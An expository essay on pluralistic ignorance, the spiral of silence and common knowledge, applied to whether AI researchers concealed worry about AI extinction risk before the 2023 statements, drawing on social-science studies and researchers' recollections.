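# Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge of AI risk concern among AI researchers

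## Why people in a group hide a worry that others share

In May 2023 Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed the field held only "a handful of doomers". He said that many people would express concern about the technology in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

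"Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the worst such catastrophe, the death of all or nearly all humans. Long before anyone asked whether AI researchers hide this worry from one another, social scientists had two theories of why people in a group hide their views. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most other members do not. The other is the spiral of silence, in which people who feel outnumbered stay quiet and so make their view look even rarer. Either could produce what Hendrycks described, but so could an employer who punishes researchers for talking about the risk. A quiet researcher may also simply not be worried.

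### Pluralistic ignorance

The American psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". He argued that people need to know what their peers feel and do, but have to infer it from limited and sometimes misleading information. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Miller (2023) points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* that the word "ignorance" is a little misleading, since a group in this state is confidently wrong about its own opinion rather than unsure of it.

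Katz surveyed college students about admitting racial minorities to their fraternities. Most white members said they had no personal objection, yet most consistently voted to keep minorities out. Those who had no objection mistakenly believed that most other members objected.

The classic modern study, which Miller and Deborah Prentice published in 1993, concerns drinking at Princeton University. In the first of its four parts, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with Princeton students' drinking habits, and how comfortable the average student felt. Their own comfort averaged 5.3, and they put the average student's at 7.0. A representative sample cannot be that much less comfortable than the average student, so the respondents as a group overestimated their peers' comfort. In another part, students also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends.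 A further part followed students over a semester and found that men's attitudes moved toward the norm they wrongly perceived, while women's did not change. A false norm can therefore become a true one if it lasts long enough. The gap between self and peer ratings could also arise if students understated their own comfort to the researchers, which is a problem for any survey that compares what people say about themselves with what they say about others.

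Pluralistic ignorance is different from the false consensus effect, the tendency to think that others are more like oneself than they are. Miller separates the two statistically. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's real average and the average its members perceive. A group can show both. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 60 of them worried about AI. The worried researchers guess on average that 45 are worried, and the unworried ones guess 25. The worried researchers' higher guess is false consensus, and the fact that both groups guess below 60 is pluralistic ignorance. So if worried researchers see more worry around them than unworried ones do, that is not evidence against Hendrycks's claim.

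People in a large group can misjudge what the group thinks because nobody sees everyone, and the members they do see may be unusual. Miller cites prison studies in which the guards and inmates with the most hardline views were the most likely to appoint themselves spokesmen, which made each side look more hardline than it was. At Vassar College, a vocal minority of very liberal students and teachers led the rest to overestimate how liberal their peers were.

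People in a small group can misjudge one another even when everyone is in plain view, because people put on a front. Miller and Cathy McFarland gave participants a confusing assignment and the chance to ask the experimenter about it. Participants who kept quiet attributed their own silence to fear of embarrassment, but assumed the others were silent because they understood. Meeting more colleagues will therefore correct an unrepresentative sample, but it won't help much if the new colleagues are also hiding their worries.

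People can also misjudge what others in their group think when nobody is hiding anything. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people revise their own attitudes and their beliefs about others at different speeds. When opinion shifts, beliefs about others lag behind, and the gap grows to a peak and then shrinks. Two accurate surveys of the same group, taken at different points in this process, can therefore differ on whether pluralistic ignorance exists. An AI researcher who formed a picture of colleagues' views some years ago and has not updated it would underrate their concern today.

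### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German opinion researcher, proposed the spiral of silence in 1974. *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) describes the theory as a chain of steps. People fear social isolation, so they monitor the climate of opinion through the mass media and the people around them, using what Noelle-Neumann called a quasi-statistical sense. They then compare that climate with their own view. People who think they are in the majority speak freely, while those who think they are in the minority fall silent or at least disguise their views. Their silence makes the apparent minority look smaller to everyone else, so more of its members go quiet. The process repeats and may eventually change public opinion itself.

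On Miller's reading, the spiral can start with a vocal minority that is mistaken for the majority. The real majority feels outnumbered and begins to conform, so even an observer who knows many of its members will misjudge what most people think. *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers* reproduces this in a simulation whose agents learn from the approval or disapproval they meet when they speak. In the simulation, a minority that acts as a cohesive whole can silence a majority, and this takes only a slight increase in its members' tendency to interact with one another.

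Some people speak up even when their view seems unpopular. Noelle-Neumann called them the "hard core" and the "avant-garde". They help explain how a widespread worry in a field could look like the view of a few eccentrics. If moderately worried people stay quiet and only the hard core talks, colleagues and outsiders will come to associate the worry with the hard core.

Staying silent about a worry is different from preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure. A worried researcher who joins in laughing at "doomers" over lunch is falsifying. This distorts colleagues' picture of the group more than saying nothing would, because it gives them false information about the researcher's view rather than none.

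Critics have questioned several steps in Noelle-Neumann's theory. Eilders and colleagues list doubts about whether everyone fears isolation equally and whether people can judge how opinion is distributed across a whole society. The best-known criticism, which the measurements support, is that Noelle-Neumann paid too much attention to the mass media and too little to family, friends and colleagues.

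### How strong the effect is

The first meta-analysis, by Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan in 1997, pooled 17 studies and found a correlation of about .05 between feeling that others agree and being willing to speak, which is statistically significant but very small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of .10. The effect was no weaker online than offline.

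A correlation of .10 is still small. If half of a group feels supported and half speaks up, it means that about 55 percent of those who feel supported speak, against 45 percent of those who feel outnumbered. The correlation rises to .34, or 67 percent against 33, when people talk to family, friends or neighbors about "obtrusive" issues, meaning issues they meet in their own lives. People seem to find it harder to disagree with those they will see again tomorrow than with strangers on a train, Noelle-Neumann's favorite test case. Colleagues in a research group are more like friends than strangers, and AI is part of their daily lives, so the larger correlation may be the better guide to a laboratory, though this is an extrapolation.

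These averages may be too low. *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019) notes that many studies asked people whether they would speak in an imagined situation, where there is nobody to fear. Most also measured people only once, although the spiral develops over time. The paper cites a review of 32 such studies, 28 of which ignored the timing of the test or got it wrong. A test run before the spiral starts or after it ends may find no effect. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* (Matthes) is one of the few exceptions. It used three waves of survey data on unemployment to relate changes in the opinion climate to changes in what people expressed, and found support for the dynamic version of the theory.

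More recently, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) gathered 439 responses across twelve politically oriented Reddit communities for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*. They chose topics that members agreed were acceptable to discuss, so that community rules would not explain any silence. Participants who thought they were in the minority kept silent 72.1 percent of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. The comparison matters more than the 72.1 percent figure, because most people in online communities rarely post anything. Participants were more willing to share minority views in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content.

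The spiral of silence is real, but its average effect is modest. Feeling outnumbered makes people less likely to speak up, but it doesn't silence them completely. If nearly everyone in a field who held a worry kept it quiet for years, something besides the spiral was probably at work, or fewer people were worried than it later seemed.

### Three causes of silence that look alike

The model that Gavrilets and colleagues built is useful here for a second reason: its central equation has a separate term for each thing that might keep a person quiet. Each person chooses an action x. Applied to AI, x = 1 means voicing worry, x = −1 means publicly siding with the unworried, and x = 0 means silence. The person picks whichever gives the highest utility:

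u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is what a person gains by supporting the new view, and c is what they lose by expressing any view. The person's private attitude is y, which ranges from −1 to 1, and ỹ is their estimate of the others' average attitude. The weight k₁ is how much the person cares about being true to themselves, and k₂ is how much they care about fitting in. The value of staying silent is always zero, so a worried person prefers speaking to silence only if b + k₁y + k₂ỹ is greater than c.

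Some invented numbers show how this works. Set b to zero, both weights to 1 and the cost to 0.5, and take a researcher whose worry is 0.6 among colleagues whose worry also averages 0.6. If the researcher judges them correctly, the sum is 1.2, well above the cost, and the researcher speaks. If the researcher thinks they average −0.3, the sum falls to 0.3 and silence wins. Now give the researcher the correct belief again but raise the cost to 1.5, as a threat of dismissal might. Silence wins again. Finally, put the cost back to 0.5 and make everyone's worry a faint 0.1, correctly perceived: the sum is 0.2, and once more nobody talks. An observer in the corridor would see three quiet researchers and have no means of telling them apart. (The equation covers falsification too. Return to the researcher with a worry of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5, double the weight on fitting in, let the researcher put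 colleagues at −0.8, and the best choice becomes x = −1.)

A survey can do better than the observer in the corridor, provided it asks about colleagues as well as about oneself.

| Cause of silence | Own view, asked anonymously | Guess about colleagues | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging peers | Worried | Too low | Show people the real distribution of views |
| Fear of punishment by peers or employers | Worried | Roughly right | Lower the cost of speaking, through anonymity or legal protection |
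| No concern to voice | Not worried | Low, and roughly right | None; only evidence about the risk itself would change anything |

Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views are the most important data. A gap between anonymous and signed answers shows that people are holding something back, but it doesn't show why, because misjudging colleagues' views and fear both produce such a gap.

The remedies differ because information removes only some fears. Miller cites Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a case where information worked quickly. Its supporters tried to suppress straw polls, and support for the ban collapsed when polls revealed how many people opposed it. That evidence is anecdotal, but Schroeder and Prentice (1998) ran an experiment. They had some entering students discuss drinking in terms of peers and the campus norm, and others discuss it in terms of individual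 decisions. The peer discussion reduced heavy drinking, most of all among students who were sensitive to social pressure. The Center for AI Safety had a similar remedy in mind for AI. It wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

But Miller asks the reader to imagine white parents in the 1950s United States who learn that most of their white neighbors would also let their children play with Black children. They might still hesitate, because a rebuke from one neighbor is unpleasant even when ten others would approve. An employer can discourage people even more strongly, because a manager who can dismiss a researcher does not need a majority and keeps that power even if a survey shows that the whole office is worried. Gavrilets and colleagues likewise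 conclude that accurate information works best in cultures with flexible norms, while in strict ones making it less risky to speak up does more good.

In practice, the causes overlap. For example, a researcher may fear punishment because they overestimate how many colleagues would punish someone for voicing worry. Worried researchers may also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons, such as thinking that others have already made the point or that speaking would achieve nothing. Miller warns that researchers have mostly used pluralistic ignorance to explain results they came across by chance, and seldom to predict anything. Few studies correct people's perceptions and then check whether their behavior changes. Because the concept is easy to apply after the fact, using it to explain the behavior of AI researchers should require more evidence than a plausible story.

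Four questions help to separate the causes of silence in an actual case: what researchers believed in private, what they thought their colleagues believed, what they said in public and were penalized for saying, and what changed afterwards. Anonymous answers are the best evidence of private belief, although worried people may be more willing to reply. Only a metasurvey, which also asks respondents to predict how the others will answer, directly measures what they think their colleagues believe, and memories of the earlier mood are a poor substitute. For public statements, it matters whether the penalty came from colleagues or from an employer, and whether anyone actually suffered it. If misjudgment was keeping people quiet, then learning the real numbers should raise their estimates of their colleagues' concern and lead more of them to speak, even if private concern stays the same. If private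 concern rose over the same months because AI had improved, an increase in talk is weak evidence of why people had been silent before.

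## How a public statement can change what people dare to say

Researchers worried about AI may keep quiet even after learning how many colleagues share their worry, if each of them learns it alone. Suppose a survey finds that seven in ten people at a laboratory are worried, and someone emails the result to everyone there by blind copy, so that no one can see the other recipients. Everyone now knows the figure, but a researcher who would raise the subject only if others would too has to guess who else received the email and whether those people think anyone else did. Making the recipients visible would remove much of the guesswork. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, uses these two kinds of email to explain why a message's effect can depend on whether its recipients know about one another.

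### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact that everyone in a group knows is mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge only if everyone also knows that the others know it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann developed a simple mathematical version in the 1970s.

An announcement can change behavior even if everyone already knew its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a puzzle about a group of friends eating spareribs. Two of them, call them Ann and Bob, have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own face. Ann and Bob can see each other's, so they both know that at least one person is messy. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy people have wiped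 their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. If Ann's face had been clean, Bob would have seen no messy faces, concluded that the cook meant him, and wiped his face. He didn't, so Ann realizes that her own face is messy, and Bob reasons the same way about his. At the second ring they both wipe their faces. Everyone already knew what the cook announced, but until he announced it, Ann didn't know that Bob knew.

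People don't reason through endless levels of who knows what, and philosophers and economists have proposed weaker versions of common knowledge. In an office, the first few levels probably matter most. Chwe points out that two people can establish them just by making eye contact when something happens.

Governments that fear protest have an interest in preventing common knowledge. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread, and major riots followed. The government later gradually shrank the loaves instead and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice that their own loaf had changed, but could not tell how many others had noticed.

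Pluralistic ignorance is therefore only one way a group can lack common knowledge. The group's members may all know what the others think and still hesitate to speak, because they don't know that the others know it too.

Common knowledge helps with what Chwe calls a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act if enough others do. It does not help with a free rider problem, in which each person would rather leave the action to others no matter how many take part. A researcher who is glad when colleagues warn about AI risk, but would always prefer to stay out of it, is a free rider. Publicity won't persuade that researcher to speak up, though rewards or penalties might.

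### Ten researchers and their thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks, so the threshold depends on a person's circumstances as well as their convictions. For example, teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it.

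Suppose ten researchers are all worried about AI, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of the others have. If those numbers are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the first researcher speaks without waiting for anyone, and the rest follow.

| Round | Already speaking | Thresholds of those who join | Speaking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
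| 3 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 and 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Granovetter wrote this process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the number of people speaking in round t and F(r) is the number whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

If the 0 becomes a 1, F(0) is zero and nobody ever speaks, although the ten are as worried as before. A visitor would think the first group was alarmed and the second complacent. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

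The second group would be just as happy with everyone speaking, since each researcher would have nine others for company and the most cautious needs only eight. They can't get there one at a time, but an organizer can collect their signatures in private and publish them all at once. Signing is safest if the organizer promises to publish only when at least nine people have signed, because every signer is then sure of at least eight others. Without that promise, a few refusals could ruin the plan. If two of the three researchers with a threshold of 1 refused, the remaining eight would have seven others each, which is too few for the one who needs eight. If that person withdrew, the one who needs seven would have only six, and so on until nobody was left. (If the two most cautious researchers refused instead, the other eight would have all the company they needed.)

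Real groups are less fragile than this. Two researchers with thresholds of 1 could set off the whole second group by agreeing privately to speak at the same time. Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, studied people who tell their acquaintances their thresholds, and concluded that "bandwagon" models overstate how fragile collective action is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior also makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact thresholds. The lack of one bold person therefore poorly explains years of silence across a whole field. More likely, worried researchers seldom discussed the subject even in private, their conversations did not reach far enough, or their thresholds were much higher than those in the example.

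Private conversations can also mislead, because people tend to meet others who share their preferences. *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2019) found that this limits what they learn about everyone else. A worried researcher whose friends are all worried learns little from them about the rest of the field.

In Granovetter's model, people respond to what others have already done, while in Kuran's (1989) model of preference falsification, built to explain revolutions, they respond to what they expect others to do. They weigh their reputation against being true to themselves, much as in the equation Gavrilets and colleagues use, and a position benefits their reputation more when they expect more people to support it. In one of Kuran's worked cases, opposition to the government has a tipping point at 50 percent. Open support falls back to zero if people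 expect less than that, because too few join to meet the expectation, and climbs to 80 percent if they expect more. In another case, the opposition can offer its supporters more, and the tipping point is only 20 percent. A statement that raised expected support from 10 to 30 percent would therefore have no lasting effect in the first case, but would lead everyone in the second to support the opposition openly.

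Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of group they are looking at. Kuran notes that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before his monarchy fell. The model also weights the shares by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Similarly, a few famous signers of a statement about AI may matter more than many unknown ones.

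A statement can also backfire. Suppose only three of the ten researchers are worried, and each will speak openly only if four others do. If an organizer publishes all three names, each signer sees only two others. All ten researchers then have good reason to believe that the three are as isolated as they feared.

### A field experiment in Saudi Arabia

These models assume that people's beliefs about others affect what they do. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 attended sessions of about 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how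 many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men a chart of how the room had actually answered. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Without the chart, 23 percent chose the service. With it, 32 percent did. Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 percent, while the chart had no significant effect on men who had overestimated it. (The difference between the two effects was not itself statistically significant.)

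Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and reached about three-quarters of them.

| Reported by the husband | Did not see the chart | Saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (difference not significant) |
| Share of neighbors he thought supportive | 43.9% | 56.6% |

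In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls, which paid 20 percent more. Hearing that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share of women who chose the mall job from 18 to about 33 percent.

The men may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey in which some respondents said how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones. Comparing answers for lists with and without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80 percent support, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly. In another survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, while those who discussed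 it very often underestimated it by 4. This correlation fits the spiral of silence, but it doesn't show whether silence caused the misjudgment or resulted from it.

The main experiment is good evidence that correcting people's beliefs about their peers can change what they do, and that the effect can last for months. Each man saw the chart privately and had no way of knowing which of his neighbors had seen it, so the experiment is not evidence about common knowledge. Learning the truth privately was enough to change what some men did. A public announcement might have had a larger effect, but the experiment did not test one.

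The result may not carry over to AI researchers, for several reasons. The men gave up $5 and their households stood to gain a wage, whereas a researcher who speaks out may lose one. The men feared the disapproval of the same neighbors whose opinions they had misjudged, so the chart addressed that fear directly. A researcher at a company may fear a manager rather than a peer. The Saudi majority was also very large, and a chart can't reassure people who really are in the minority.

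Another difference is that the Saudi question was about what society should allow, while the question of AI risk is largely about what will happen. Learning that many experts are worried gives a researcher a reason to worry more. So if more researchers speak up after a statement, it may have persuaded some of them instead of freeing them to say what they already believed. Bursztyn and colleagues could not completely rule out persuasion in their experiment either, since they did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart.

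### What a statement needs in order to work

A public statement can correct researchers' estimates of their colleagues' concern only if those estimates were too low. If researchers already know that their colleagues are worried, the statement may still make it safer to speak. A company may find it harder to dismiss fifty signers than one, just as each rioter's chance of arrest falls as a riot grows.

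Readers also have to believe the signers. The barbecue puzzle works only if the cook tells the truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out. Gavrilets and colleagues note that people can misread even honest signals, by suspecting a hidden motive or treating a casual "like" on social media as wholehearted support. Readers might see a chief executive's signature as advertising, or a colleague's polite signature as deep alarm. A signature is most informative when it comes from someone readers had thought unconcerned, since one from a well-known worrier hardly changes anyone's estimate of how concerned the field is.

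The audience must also see that others see the statement. During the 1996 Republican primary, callers for Bob Dole's campaign phoned Iowa voters more than ten thousand times to attack a rival's tax plan. A campaign spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored Dole's television commercials. But as Chwe observes, people who received a call had little idea whether anyone else had, while people who saw a commercial knew that others were watching it too. For the same reason, an open letter on the front page of a newspaper can create common knowledge among researchers, while the same figures in a specialist journal can't, even if every researcher in the field eventually reads the journal.

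Finally, the text has to be broad enough for many people to sign. People with the same threshold may have different politics, which Granovetter illustrates with the phrase "strange bedfellows". Someone may also join an effort they would have designed differently because they prefer it to staying out. A short, general statement lets such people sign together by leaving out whatever would divide them.

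But readers learn less from each name on a broad statement. The Saudi statement, for example, said only that women should be *allowed* to work outside the home. Even among the men who saw that most of the room agreed, only about a third gave up $5 to help their own wives look for a job. Some may have had other reasons for declining, such as a wife who was happy with her work at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but it found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

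A milder public statement about AI can attract more signatures but reveal less about what the signers want. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 of 100 researchers would sign a sentence calling AI a serious danger, 30 would sign one putting the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, and 12 would sign a call to stop building more powerful systems. The first sentence would attract five times as many names as the last and be much better at showing worried researchers that others share their concern. But nobody could tell from the 60 names whether 12 of the signers want to stop or 50 do. A signer who wants to stop and one who only wants more money for safety research could each cite all 60 names in support of their own policy.

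## Reports of a taboo in AI research before 2023, and the fire alarm argument

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". Krueger came across machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, through online lectures in 2012. He was already worried that AI much smarter than people could kill everyone when he went to study in Montreal, and he hoped the experts would have good reasons to be calm. He said he found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

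Both descriptions can be true of the same field, since a taboo might frighten the few who are worried and also keep everyone else from starting to think about the risk. But the more of Krueger's colleagues who were not thinking about extinction, the less of the concern expressed publicly in 2023 they can have already held.

### What researchers remember

Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, a *New Scientist* article of April 2023, emphasized inattention and called the main reasons for it "cultural and historical". By 2012, after several rounds of hype that came to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and had turned to specific tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often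 didn't know the arguments.

Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, supervised Krueger's master's degree. In autumn 2023 Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that in machine learning the risk "was not a subject". He knew that Krueger was very concerned but didn't pay much attention, because he thought the danger was far away and the benefits would come first. So at least one student did voice his concern to a senior researcher, who listened but carried on as before.

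In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that in 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. He suspects that people brush such thoughts aside because it is painful to think that their life's work might be destructive. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* similarly argues that the field's inaction owed less to a confident belief that AI would go well than to a vague sense that things go well by default.

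In 2015 Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with a reporter from the *New Yorker* listening, that he expected political systems to use advanced AI to terrorize people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told the reporter that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect AI smarter than people before 2070, and when he left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about AI, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was at least 30 to 50 years off. He can hardly have been hiding his pessimism, which had appeared in a national magazine, and seems instead to have regarded the danger as a problem for later.

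Russell had raised the subject before any of them. His textbook with Peter Norvig, which became the standard one in AI, has included a section called "What if we do succeed?" since its first edition in 1995. That is almost exactly the question Krueger says the field had stopped asking. The subject therefore wasn't strictly taboo, although the section was in the last chapter, which students could skip.

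Most of these memories come from people who later campaigned. Campaigners have a reason to remember a taboo, because it explains why so few experts spoke up sooner and makes those who did look brave. Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, named no one to the committee who had lost a job or a grant for talking. He says he has talked about the risk at every opportunity for over a decade, and he still became a professor. His own success proves little, since anyone whose career the subject had ended would be less likely to be invited to testify. Bengio's account deserves more weight, because it doesn't make him look good. Researchers who were never worried rarely write about it, so we lack their testimony on whether they would have thought less of a worried colleague.

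### Ninety-seven conversations before ChatGPT

Interviews from before 2023 avoid the problem of hindsight. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT was released. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and took the other five on recommendation. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so researchers worried about them should not have been especially likely to accept.

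About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Over video call, Gates then presented the argument that very intelligent AI will not pursue quite the goals its makers had in mind, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five of the 97 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, so those 30 hadn't been keeping quiet about a worry over alignment before the interview. When Gates followed up about half a year later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

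Interviewees who called an argument valid did not necessarily fear extinction. Seventeen interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought general AI was less dangerous than other large threats to humanity. Gates also argued back when interviewees objected, which may have led some to agree out of politeness.

Some of what Gates heard suggests embarrassment. Interviewees very often complained about the public's "Terminator" picture of AI, and researchers who associate the subject with a film about killer robots have a reason to avoid it whether or not they are worried. But most had also never thought 50 years ahead, and nothing in their jobs encouraged them to. The interviews can't show whether they misjudged one another. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar*, Gates asked what interviewees would want their colleagues to believe about AI, not what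 they thought their colleagues believed. A survey of language researchers measured those perceptions later the same year.

### The Puerto Rico letter

Seven years before Gates's interviews, an open letter was written to make the subject respectable. In late 2014, Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said that AI could end the human race, but neither was an AI researcher. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that was closed to journalists. Leading AI researchers discussed AI's future there with economists, lawyers and people who had long worried about extinction.

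The letter that came out of the meeting recommended research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It did not mention extinction, give dates or ask anyone to stop anything. A longer accompanying document listed research topics, from the legal liability of self-driving cars to keeping control of superintelligent machines. Russell, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Musk, Hawking and the founders of DeepMind signed the letter, as did thousands of others eventually.

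Tegmark wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that the conference helped make AI safety mainstream. The funding that followed is easier to verify than a change in attitudes. Musk pledged $10 million within days, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million of it to 37 research projects. A grant gives researchers a reason other than fear to work on safety, so they can do so without seeming frightened.

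The letter was nearly useless, though, for telling who was worried. LeCun signed it and later became one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings. Bengio signed it four years before he read Russell's book and eight years before the danger became a lasting concern for him. A young researcher who read the list of names in 2015 could reasonably conclude that studying how to make AI safe was now acceptable, but not that any particular signer feared for humanity.

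### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

The letter hadn't settled what researchers could comfortably say about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no future event would make it socially safe to act on the prospect of AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. His essay starts from a classic experiment in social psychology.

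In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) piped what looked like smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it, or 75 percent. Of 10 who each sat with two actors pretending not to care, one did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student in these groups had independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report per group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The smoke was actually reported in three of the eight groups, or 38 percent.

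Yudkowsky interprets this as pluralistic ignorance among three nervous students, all trying to look calm. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by creating common knowledge that people can leave without looking foolish. It is less useful as evidence of fire, since most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a better sign.

The students described it differently. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two, in different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. If they had decided there was no fire, their neighbors' calm did more to keep them from becoming worried than to make them hide a worry. Latané and Darley favored this explanation, and it is close to Bengio's account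 of himself. An anonymous survey would miss this kind of influence, because researchers reassured by calm colleagues would truthfully say they weren't worried, and the survey would count them with people who had examined the danger and found it small.

A study of video recordings from several countries, quoted on the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually intervene in real public fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the signs of danger from AI in 2017 were more ambiguous, like the smoke.

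Yudkowsky thought the signs of approaching AGI would remain ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and skeptics could say the same of any later success. Even experts close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw one three years later. Leading AI scientists had written that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once their systems seemed really intelligent to them. Yudkowsky pointed out that AGI would more or less exist by then.

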